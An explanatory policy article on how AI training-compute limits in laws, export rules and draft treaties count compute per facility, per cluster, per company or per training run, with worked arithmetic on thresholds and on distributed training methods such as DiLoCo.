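# Counting compute in AI treaties: limits per facility, per company and in total

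## What a compute limit can count

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to produce an AI model. Since 2023 the United States and the European Union have used it to decide which models fall under special legal duties, and some researchers have drafted treaties that would cap it. Any such rule has to specify whether it counts the chips in one building, the chips one company controls, the chips in one country, or the operations that go into one model. The same activity can be within one of these limits and over another, because a developer can train a single model on chips in several places at once. If a limit applies to each place separately, the developer can comply with it even when the total is more than the drafters meant to allow.

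No treaty limiting training compute was in force in early December 2026, so the wording available to a drafter comes from laws, proposed rules and model agreements. The United States and China agreed in September to a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the public record doesn't show them discussing compute limits. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) cover exchanges of views and a communication channel for AI incidents. In October, Salib (2026) was still discussing how the two countries might reach a deal on the pace of AI development, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary's account of that meeting includes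 no compute limit (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*); the two leaders expected to meet again in mid-December. A binding AI convention had 21 signatories by June (Council of Europe, 2026), but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no ceiling on compute.

### Total work and capacity

Compute rules use two units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is a unit of work equal to one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations in its training. FLOP/s measures capacity, the number of operations a chip or a site can perform each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a US law journal, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s would be the car's speed. Heim (2024) recommends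 in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that legislators write "FLOP" for the quantity, because readers can mistake the "FLOPs" in the EU's AI Act for a speed.

Capacity is usually measured against the H100, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA released in 2022. CodeSOTA's *H100 SXM* (2026) gives its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic as 989 trillion FLOP/s. One H100-equivalent is that speed, rounded to 990 trillion. Ten thousand H100s at peak speed perform 9.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so a training run on them would take about 117 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in a since-revoked US executive order of 2023. At 40 per cent of peak speed, which is plausible in practice, the run would take about 290 days. A hundred thousand H100s at that same percentage would take about a month. A cap on capacity therefore slows a training run, but it limits the run's total compute only if the treaty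 also limits how long the run can last.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of large groups of AI chips, warns that the H100-equivalent "isn't a well defined measurement". Epoch divides a machine's highest speed in 32-, 16- or 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice the H100's 16-bit speed. This gives 7,283 H100-equivalents for Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Dividing Frontier's 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 14,600. A treaty that sets a limit in H100-equivalents therefore also has to specify the number format, or the same machine could be over or under the limit depending on which format is used.

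Measuring total work has similar problems, because someone has to decide where the counting starts and stops. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there is no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data. They leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning on narrower data, though the EU's AI Act uses a broader definition.

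### Why compute stands in for capability

Legislators worry about what a model can do, and compute is a proxy for that. The proxy rests on scaling laws, measured relationships between training compute and a model's error. As developers add compute, data and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the error falls fairly smoothly. Practical abilities improve less predictably. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and results rose well above chance only when training compute reached around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that all-or-nothing success is often what matters, as when a sum is either right or wrong.

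The practical advantages of counting compute may matter more to a treaty drafter than the theory. A developer can calculate training compute from the model's design and the amount of data, so a duty can apply before the model exists. Cost rises roughly in step with compute, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms. Heim adds that a cloud provider can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or its data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, published a model agreement in November 2025 based on a similar practical point. MIRI's *Summary* argues that software is hard to monitor, whereas the hardware passes through a few companies.

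Compute also becomes a less reliable proxy for a model's abilities over time. By one set of estimates in the law-journal article, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, after three years a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow models that would once have needed 1.6 × 10²⁶. Fine-tuning can also add abilities for little extra compute. Both the article and Heim therefore treat a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny, and the article calls for a procedure for updating it.

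Heim also argues that compute is hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it generally gets a weaker model. This is true of total compute but not of the compute at any one site. A developer who moves half of a training run elsewhere halves the figure at the first site and, with suitable training methods, can end up with much the same model.

### From the chip to the cloud region

Large AI machines consist of servers, each holding a few chips, and a fast network that joins the servers into a cluster. The Frontier supercomputer has 37,632 AI chips in 9,408 servers, which fill 74 cabinets. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) requires a cluster to be on a continuous campus "without significant physical separation", though the campus can contain several buildings. Other definitions are based on whether fast links join the chips or whether the chips train one model together.

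Cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity, add two larger units, the availability zone and the region. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had 123 zones in 39 regions in mid-2026, according to its *Regions and Availability Zones*. Each zone is "one or more discrete data centers" with independent power and cooling. Every region has at least three zones, which are many kilometres apart but within 100 km of each other. Microsoft's *What are availability zones?* also defines a zone as a logical grouping of one or more separate data centres, but its *Describe Azure physical infrastructure* allows a region to consist of a single data centre. Google Cloud's *Geography and regions* describes zones and regions as "logical abstractions of underlying physical resources". Google's regions normally spread three or more zones over at least three data centres, but in Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal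 three zones share one or two data centres.

An availability zone can thus be bigger or smaller than a data centre. A limit per zone could give a single Google building two or three allowances, and would make several Amazon buildings share one.

Zone names don't reliably show location either. Microsoft maps zone numbers separately for each customer subscription, so the same physical zone can be zone 2 for one customer and zone 3 for another. Google Cloud's *AI Zones* describes special zones that have many AI chips, are suited to large-scale training, and are located away from the rest of their region. The AI zone for the Dallas region is in Austin, roughly 300 km away, and the one for the Council Bluffs, Iowa, region is in Lincoln, Nebraska.

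"Facility" is as ambiguous as "zone". AWS's *Global infrastructure* describes a zone's data centres as "housed in separate facilities", which suggests that a facility is about the size of a building, whereas Epoch AI's idea of a continuous campus would count many buildings as one site. Suppose that a treaty caps each facility and that a campus has four buildings, each at 90 per cent of the cap. The campus complies if each building is a facility, but it holds 3.6 times the permitted amount if the whole campus is one. If a facility is an availability zone, compliance depends on how the provider has drawn its zones.

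### Six units of account

A treaty can limit the compute used at a facility, by an organisation, by a state or to make a particular model. The table sets out the main options. Outsiders can see and inspect facilities, but limits on training runs or the companies behind them more directly address the risk that concerns the treaty.

| Unit | What the limit adds up | Who holds the figure | What attracts a drafter |
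|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | Capacity of the chips at one site | The site's operator | Inspectors can visit it and count |
| Networked cluster | Capacity of chips that fast links join | The operator's network engineers | It resembles the machine that does the training |
| Cloud provider | Capacity the provider controls, or what it rents to each customer | The provider | A few large companies already track usage |
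| Developer | All compute the company owns, rents or uses | The developer; each supplier knows its own share | The duty falls on whoever decides to train |
| Country | All capacity on its territory or under its companies' control | Perhaps nobody, until the state requires reports | States are the parties to a treaty |
| Training run | All operations that go into one model | The developer | It tracks capability most closely |

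Limits per facility fit existing arms control practice. MIRI proposes that states gather every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, few enough for inspectors to cover, and cites the START I nuclear treaty as a precedent. Inspectors who count chips can determine a site's capacity, but they can't determine from the count whether the chips trained a model or answered users' questions. For a widely used model, answering questions can eventually take far more compute than training did. The count also doesn't show whether the site was working with another one.

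A limit on clusters deals with part of this, since it counts chips that can work together. It is harder to inspect, because inspectors have to establish how the network runs as well as how many chips there are. Clusters also change, so a treaty would need a rule to decide when an old declaration is no longer valid. Epoch AI, for example, opens a new record when an upgrade raises a cluster's performance by more than 20 per cent or replaces most of its chips.

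Providers can add up a customer's use across all their own sites, which no site inspector can do. But a developer that rents from three providers and also owns a data centre leaves four partial records, and each provider sees only its own. Finding a workload in several zones is very weak evidence of evasion, because spreading work this way is ordinary practice. Google Cloud advises customers to do it to protect against outages, and will choose the zone itself if the customer has no preference.

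The developer chose to train the model and is in the best position to combine those records, but it is hard to decide which compute is the developer's. According to Epoch AI, the owner of the chips can differ from both the owner of the data centre and the company that rents the machine long-term. Google, for example, leases some of its cloud data centres from other firms. A limit that counts only the compute a company owns may miss most of the compute used by a company that rents.

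National totals fit the form of a treaty, but outsiders can only estimate them. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips amounted to more than 15 million H100-equivalents. It used financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales figures are often undisclosed, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Locating the chips is even harder. Epoch AI's cluster database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster computing power in early 2025, and about 2 per cent of the NVIDIA chips designed for sale in China. Drafters also have to decide whether rented capacity counts towards the total of the country where the chips are or that of the customer's country. Chinese entities, for example, rent computing power in data centres abroad, a practice that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in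 November 2026, as AsiaOne reported.

Scaling laws relate a model's capability to the compute used to train it, so the training run is the natural unit for a limit on capability. The developer usually has a good estimate of that compute before the run begins, since a frontier run occupies tens of thousands of chips and costs too much to start without a plan. But an inspector at one site may see only part of the run, and a treaty body has to rely on the developer's declaration or combine the records of every site involved to get the total.

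## How laws and draft treaties define what is counted

Drafters rarely state that a limit applies to each site separately. The method of counting usually follows from four parts of the text, which may be several pages apart: the unit, the measure, the number, and any rule for adding sites together. The unit is what the limit applies to, such as a data centre, a cluster or a model. The measure is either total computation in FLOP or computing capacity in FLOP/s.

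Suppose a treaty forbids any data centre from having more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s of computing capacity, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s. Because the treaty has no rule for adding sites together, a company with three data centres of 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s each would comply, even though it has 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in total.

If a treaty forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, it doesn't need a separate rule for adding up compute across sites, because all operations used to train a model count towards the same total wherever they take place. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one model and which operations belong to it.

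The rule for adding sites together is often part of a definition. A limit on "clusters" may apply to one building or to many distant sites, depending on how the text defines a cluster, so a reviewer should read the definitions before the limit. A group of machines has to meet every condition in a definition if they are joined with "and", but only one if they are joined with "or".

### The single data centre in Executive Order 14110

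The clearest example of counting by site is Executive Order 14110, a domestic US order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report large training runs and large computing clusters, including the location and total computing power of each cluster, but it did not limit how much compute they could use.

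Harned explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a cluster came under this duty only if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by networking of 100 Gbit/s (gigabits per second), and had a combined theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The machines could be connected indirectly, so if machine A had a fast link to B, and B had one to C, all three belonged to the same cluster. Machines in different data centres did not, however fast the links between them were.

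The order counted integer or floating-point operations without fixing a number format. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, but about 50,500 at their 8-bit speed. An operator with 70,000 H100s could therefore have been above or below the threshold, depending on the format. The order also gave no method for measuring the 100 Gbit/s, which could mean the speed of each machine's connection or the combined speed of all the links between two groups of machines.

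The order also set a threshold for models, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to report any training run above that figure, wherever it took place, so a run spread over several data centres was reportable even if none of the data centres was. The part of the order on foreign customers of US cloud providers used the same figure to help define which models could be useful for malicious cyber activity. As Harned points out, the threshold applied there only if the training took place on a cluster of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre. A foreign customer's run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, divided equally between two data centres that were each too small to qualify, fell outside this definition.

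That second use is more instructive for a treaty drafter. The order combined total work, which doesn't depend on location, with a condition that did, so the whole test depended on location. Harned warned that advances in distributed training might let developers train frontier models without triggering the duties that apply to clusters.

### How two later proposals changed the definition

Two US proposals from 2024, neither of which became law, kept the order's capacity figure of 10²⁰ operations per second but dropped its requirement of a single data centre.

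California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Harned noted, while the bill was before the legislature, that it used the order's thresholds for networking and capacity but didn't require a single data centre to meet them. But the bill still described the connection as data-centre networking, so a company could have argued that a long-distance link between two sites didn't count. A drafter who wants to include such links should say so, since deleting the words "single data centre" may not be enough.

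The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 would have put the order's reporting duties into effect. It also left out the single-site condition but raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. The department had not finalized the rule when the order's revocation removed the basis for it.

The Commerce proposal widens the definition by dropping the words about a single data centre, but narrows it by requiring a faster link. For example, two data centres with 60,000 H100s each, connected at 200 Gbit/s, have a combined capacity of about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The executive order treats them as two sites, each below the threshold. SB 1047 treats them as one cluster above it, provided that the link counts as data-centre networking. The Commerce proposal also treats them as two sites below the threshold, because the link is too slow for them to count as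 one cluster.

A bandwidth condition can have much the same effect as a location condition, because links inside a data centre are usually much faster than links between distant ones. The higher the threshold, the more closely a "networked cluster" resembles a single site. Whether 100 or 300 Gbit/s is a sensible threshold depends on how much data distant groups of chips have to exchange to train one model together. If they can manage with less than 100 Gbit/s, both thresholds are too high to identify all the chips that can take part in one run.

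### Thresholds on a model's total compute

The laws now in force that directly address training count compute per model. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having high-impact capabilities, and so as posing systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of such models have had extra duties since August 2025. California's SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Both laws let developers exceed the threshold but place further obligations on those who do.

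The European threshold applies to "cumulative" training compute, so the provider must add up the compute used in the whole of the training. The threshold doesn't refer to a data centre, a network or a country, and moving half of a run from Ireland to Texas doesn't change the total. The California threshold works the same way. Treaty drafters who copy either formula can count compute across sites without having to define a facility.

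The Californian threshold is ten times the European one. Harned cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $7 million to $10 million, and training one with 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $70 million to $100 million. The estimate dates from 2024 or earlier and is now out of date, but it shows why the European threshold affects many more companies than the Californian one.

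The AI Act also lets the European Commission amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also treat a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having high-impact capabilities on the basis of other evidence, such as benchmarks. This second power is useful against any arrangement that lowers the formal count without making the model weaker. But someone has to examine the model first, and by then the training is over, so a treaty that aims to prevent the training can't rely on this power alone.

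When compute is counted by model, it can also be unclear what counts as one model. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers connected six openly available models so that each could use the others' answers. The combination did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of how well models follow instructions, although each component had been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Harned considers it unclear whether existing thresholds would treat such a system as one model with the combined training compute of all six, or as six models that are each under the limit. The same question arises in a treaty, and the answer depends on which operations count towards a training run.

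### The US export rule of November 2026

The most recent text is a US export control, and it comes closer than any other law discussed here to an explicit rule for adding sites together. American rules already required a licence to send advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, but these companies could still rent such chips in data centres elsewhere. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, gives the purpose as preventing companies from circumventing the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it already applies, although the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

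The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "super intelligence" as its ordinary term for AI, because an earlier executive order made that substitution. Borrowing its wording for a treaty could confuse readers, since MIRI and others use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability.

Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they are for a data centre that will provide "significant" compute to certain customers. These customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre obtains its chips for other customers and later begins to supply significant compute to these companies, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Commercial recommender systems,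 such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, so a chip that is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic has the same score in both. An H100 scores 15,840, so the threshold equals about 758 H100-equivalents, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent of that speed, a customer with access to this much capacity could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, just under the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

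Morrison Foerster explains that the control applies when access exceeds the threshold "at a single data center *or* across 'linked data centers'". The control therefore counts compute per site or per group of linked sites, not across a provider's whole business, and includes only compute that goes to companies in the restricted group. A data centre with 50,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to Chinese companies is under the threshold. A provider with two data centres that each rent 500 to such companies is over it if the two are linked and under it if they aren't.

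It is less clear whether compute is also counted separately for each customer. Morrison Foerster refers to compute that goes "to or for companies" in the restricted countries, while the background section of the Bureau of Industry and Security's text refers to compute "to or for an entity". The difference between plural and singular can change the result. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100-equivalents at the same data centre. The total of 1,000 is over the threshold if the rule adds them together, but each company is far below it if the rule counts them separately. A treaty clause on rented compute should state explicitly whether customers are counted together or separately.

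Data centres are "linked" if a network allows them to pool their capacity, spread work among themselves "and replicate data as a unified whole". A digital connection can be enough. This describes how a cloud provider usually runs several data centres as one service, but it fits a training run less well. Two sites could train one model without balancing their workloads or copying each other's data, and a company could argue that they aren't linked because the definition joins its elements with "and". The government could reply that training one model together makes them a unified whole. Morrison Foerster recommends that operators with several sites work out whether the rule counts those sites together. It also lists the method of aggregation as a key subject for comments, so the wording may still change.

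The same rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The government had announced in May 2025 that it would replace the Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says was never enforced. Older commentary may still describe it as current law.

### Three proposals for an international regime

Draft international agreements mostly count training runs. An early example, a 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap, would prohibit AI systems above a "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those between that figure and a "danger threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP. Both thresholds refer to the compute needed to develop a system, regardless of where it is trained. Sites matter only for verification. States would report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the draft gives no number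 for "large", so two governments could submit very different lists in good faith.

A more serious problem is that the draft's definition of FLOP includes only operations in 32-bit arithmetic. Developers of large models do most of their training in 16-bit or shorter formats, which don't count on a literal reading, so a run of 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic could be recorded as close to zero. The drafters can't have intended this, and a review conference could correct it, but it shows that a limit on total work can use the right unit and still fail because of how that unit is defined. The draft also refers to the compute "required" to develop a system. "Used" would be better, because a developer who had used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP might claim that a more efficient team would have required only half as much.

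*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out the "Pause Button" proposal, a policy framework for stopping large training runs by controlling access to compute. It recommends FLOP and FLOP/s as the main triggers, and cites 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster's capacity and 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling for training as examples from regulatory proposals. The capacity figure matches the one in Executive Order 14110, and the training figure matches the EU's. A drafter who adopts these figures still has to decide how to combine several sites and, for the capacity figure, what makes a group of chips one cluster.

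Al Ramiah and colleagues considered the speed of the links between chips as another trigger. They concluded that it is too complex and variable, although it could inform secondary checks. By contrast, the Commerce proposal and MIRI's draft rely on it. Leaving out link speed makes a clause simpler and avoids arguments over how to measure it. But a treaty that limits the capacity of clusters then needs another criterion for counting sites together, such as a common owner or a common task.

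### MIRI's covered chip cluster

MIRI's model agreement of November 2025, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), limits training runs and separately defines the hardware that states must monitor. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are strict by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, four times the agreement's limit for new models.

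The hardware definition is in *Article II* of MIRI's draft. A covered chip cluster is "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with a capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

- they are "physically co-located";
- they have "inter-node aggregate bandwidth" greater than 25 Gbit/s, which means the sum of the bandwidth between separate servers;
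- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

Under MIRI's draft, chips need to meet only one of these tests, so co-location is sufficient but not necessary. This is the main difference from Executive Order 14110, where a cluster had to meet the conditions on location and networking at the same time. *Article II* gives as one example "three eight-way H100 HGX servers residing in the same building". These servers hold 24 H100s and count as a cluster even if no cable runs between them. Two such servers don't count, because they hold exactly 16 and the capacity has to be greater than 16.

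The bandwidth test has no geographical limit. It is easier to meet than the American tests because its threshold is lower and applies to the combined bandwidth of all the links. Ten links of 3 Gbit/s each total 30 Gbit/s, which is above the 25 Gbit/s threshold, so the chips they join are one cluster. The two data centres joined by a 200 Gbit/s link are also one cluster under this test, although the Commerce proposal would have treated them separately. The test may include too much. A large cloud provider's ordinary connections between regions can carry far more than 25 Gbit/s, so on a literal reading most of its AI chips could be one cluster, even if they never work on the same task. This may do little harm when the definition is used for a duty to declare and monitor chips, since MIRI wants states to monitor nearly all of them anyway. It would matter more if another drafter reused the definition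 for a cap on capacity.

The joint-work test sets no minimum link speed and no maximum distance, so it covers sites connected by a slow link. Under the test, chips in two countries count as one cluster if their network connection allows them to train one model together, even if they exchange data only occasionally. MIRI's draft therefore does not count compute facility by facility. The test is hard to apply in practice. An inspector can see that servers are in the same building and can measure a link, but the test requires evidence of what the chips are doing or why their operators connected them.

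A few other points in the draft probably need tidying. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" includes unconnected chips, as long as they add up to more than 16 H100-equivalents. The three tests would then be unnecessary, and every AI chip in the world could belong to one "set". The examples suggest that the drafters meant something narrower. *Article II* also calculates "effective" capacity from the rated TPP of each chip, although the word suggests the speed that chips reach in practice. And it uses the number 15,840 both for the TPP of a single H100 and for the combined speed of 16 H100s in trillions of FLOP/s.

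TPP only partly solves the problem of number formats. A chip that is no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic scores twice as high in 16-bit, and *Article II* doesn't specify which format to use. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the Frontier supercomputer uses such chips. The same article defines FLOP more carefully, as either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number of operations in the format actually used, "whichever is higher". A developer therefore can't lower the count by choosing a different format, as it could under the 2023 draft.

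The cluster threshold and the limits on training runs are reasonably consistent for a single small site. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent of their rated speed need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. An isolated group of chips just below the monitoring threshold could therefore complete a run that needs approval, but could hardly complete a prohibited one within a useful time. In its note to the draft, MIRI says the threshold is twice what the accompanying book had described as clearly safe, and probably still safe for some time. This reassurance doesn't extend to many small groups of chips working on the same model. For those, the result depends on whether an authority can apply the joint-work test.

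### Which texts count by site

Only Executive Order 14110 made a single data centre a condition of its cluster threshold. The export rule of November 2026 starts from the data centre but also counts linked ones. None of the three international proposals counts compute only by site. The 2023 draft and the Pause Button paper set thresholds for the total compute of a training run, and MIRI's draft has both such thresholds and a cluster definition that can cover several sites. The gap left by counting only by site is therefore more a risk for future drafting than a defect in a published treaty text. It would arise if negotiators copied the order's short, familiar definition of a cluster and turned the reporting duty into a cap.

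| Text and status | Unit | Measure and number | Rule for adding sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, cluster duty (revoked January 2025) | Cluster in one data centre | Capacity: 10²⁰ operations per second | None; the count stops at the data centre |
| Commerce Department's proposed rule, cluster duty (2024, not adopted) | Networked cluster | Capacity: 10²⁰ operations per second | Adds machines with links above 300 Gbit/s |
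| California SB 1047, cluster duty (vetoed September 2024) | Networked cluster | Capacity: 10²⁰ operations per second | Adds machines with data-centre networking above 100 Gbit/s |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (in force) | Model | Work: 10²⁵ FLOP | Implicit, because all training compute counts |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Model | Work: 10²⁶ operations | Implicit, because all training compute counts |
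| US export rule (in force since 19 November 2026) | Data centre or linked data centres, for restricted customers only | Capacity: 12,000,000 TPP, about 758 H100-equivalents | Adds sites that operate as a unified whole |
| Global compute cap draft (2023, proposal) | AI system | Work: 10²¹ FLOP (regulated) and 10²⁴ FLOP (prohibited), 32-bit only | Implicit, because the limit applies to the system |
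| Pause Button framework of Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025, proposal) | Training run; cluster | Examples only: 10²⁵ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Implicit for runs; open for clusters |
| MIRI's agreement, limits on runs, in Scher and colleagues (2025, proposal) | Training run | Work: 10²² FLOP (monitored) and 10²⁴ FLOP (prohibited) | Implicit, because the limit applies to the run |
| MIRI's draft, covered chip cluster, in *Article II* (proposal) | Set of chips or networked cluster | Capacity: more than 16 H100-equivalents | Adds chips that are co-located, have over 25 Gbit/s between servers, or are networked to work together |

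## How one training run is spread over distant sites

Chips at different sites can train one model if each site works on its own share of the data. The sites have to combine their results, and the size and frequency of these exchanges determine how fast the links between them must be. Conventional methods require an exchange every few seconds, which for years kept most large runs on one site. To spread a run over several sites, a developer can now either build links fast enough for conventional methods or use newer methods that exchange far less data.

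### Data-parallel training, step by step

The usual way to divide a run between sites is data-parallel training. Every site holds a complete copy of the model, and the copies are identical at the start. Each step of the training then has four parts:

1. The developer divides a batch of training data among the sites, so that each site works on different text.
2. Each site runs its share through its copy of the model and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change each parameter to reduce the error.
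3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site changes its copy according to the same average, so the copies are identical again when the next step begins.

Averaging the gradients from all the sites gives the same gradient that a single site would have calculated from the whole batch, apart from small rounding differences. The finished model is therefore as capable as one trained in one place.

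The exchange between sites is the weak point, because no site can begin the next step until it has the average, so all of them wait for the slowest link and the slowest chip. Bigger batches mean fewer steps, but returns diminish sharply once a batch exceeds a critical size, as Epoch AI explains in its October 2025 study, *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

The number of exchanges therefore stays high. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, needed about 235,000 steps. If its developer had exchanged 32-bit gradients at every step over home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 Mbit/s, the run would have taken 5,000 years. A business connection is faster but still too slow. At 10 Gbit/s, with a delay of a tenth of a second, it could carry the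 gradients of a model with at most 560 million parameters in under a second.

### The bandwidth arithmetic

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and the sites send 2 bytes (16 bits) for each. One exchange is then 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, in each direction. If a step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange at every step, the link must carry 160 Gbit/s. If they exchange only once every 100 steps, they have 1,000 seconds to send the same amount, and 1.6 Gbit/s is enough. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 reduces this to 0.4 Gbit/s.

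The table compares these rates with the bandwidth lines in MIRI's draft, Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal.

| Pattern of exchange | Average rate | MIRI's draft: 25 Gbit/s | Executive order: 100 Gbit/s | Commerce proposal: 300 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits per parameter | 160 Gbit/s | Above | Above | Below |
| Every 100 steps, 16 bits | 1.6 Gbit/s | Below | Below | Below |
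| Every 100 steps, 4 bits | 0.4 Gbit/s | Below | Below | Below |

The Commerce line is too high to identify even conventional training of this model. With a model ten times larger and steps of the same length, exchanges at every step would need 1,600 Gbit/s, above all three lines, but exchanges every 100 steps would need only 16 Gbit/s. No fixed bandwidth line separates sites that can train together from sites that can't, because the bandwidth needed depends on model size, step length and training method.

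The table also compares two slightly different measures: the network speed referred to in the legal texts and the calculated traffic that a run produces. Two data centres with a very fast link would meet a bandwidth test even if a run used only a small part of the link's capacity.

If the sites stop training during each exchange, they also need a link much faster than the average rate. A 25 Gbit/s link carries 200 gigabytes in 64 seconds, which adds about 6 per cent to a 1,000-second round. A 1.6 Gbit/s link takes 1,000 seconds, so the sites lose half their time unless they can keep training during the transfer. Researchers have worked for several years on ways to exchange data infrequently, and to train during the exchange, without making the model worse.

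### From DiLoCo to Decoupled DiLoCo

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea of infrequent exchange to federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central computer. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication".

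In DiLoCo, each site trains its copy of the model alone for a set number of steps. The sites then compare their parameters with the last version they had in common. Suppose a parameter was 2.00 in that version and is now 1.90 at one site and 1.94 at another. It has fallen by 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08. DiLoCo treats this average as a gradient and passes it to a second optimizer, which also uses the direction of earlier rounds. The optimizer may move the parameter a little further than plain averaging, which would set it to 1.92 at every site. With M sites, the average change is Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_old − θ_m), where θ_old is the last common version and θ_m is the version at site m.

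Douillard and colleagues found that sites could train alone for up to 500 steps, cutting total traffic by a factor of 500, with only a small loss of performance. The experiments were small, using models with at most 400 million parameters, according to *INTELLECT-1 Release*, an online discussion of a later run. The loss arises because averaging separately trained copies doesn't produce quite the same model as joint training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* describes this as a trade-off for the reduced traffic.

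DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not the peak, since each site still sends the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times. Sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit and send only 4 bits per number. With all three changes, training needs about 100 times less bandwidth than conventional data-parallel training, according to Epoch AI. Streaming DiLoCo's developers found little change in model quality as long as updates arrived only a few steps late.

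How far the numbers can be shortened is still unclear. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites training one model over long-distance fibre. A very small model, with 22,000 parameters, needed about 5 bits per number and could tolerate a site missing 2 per cent of the exchanges. A language model with 70 million parameters did as well with 1 bit as with a perfect link, but only early in its training. In the same simulation, one wavelength of light would carry 52 billion 16-bit numbers per second over 1,000 km, or about 830 Gbit/s. That is well above the highest legal threshold and enough to send the updates of a 100-billion-parameter model in about two seconds. A fibre can carry many wavelengths.

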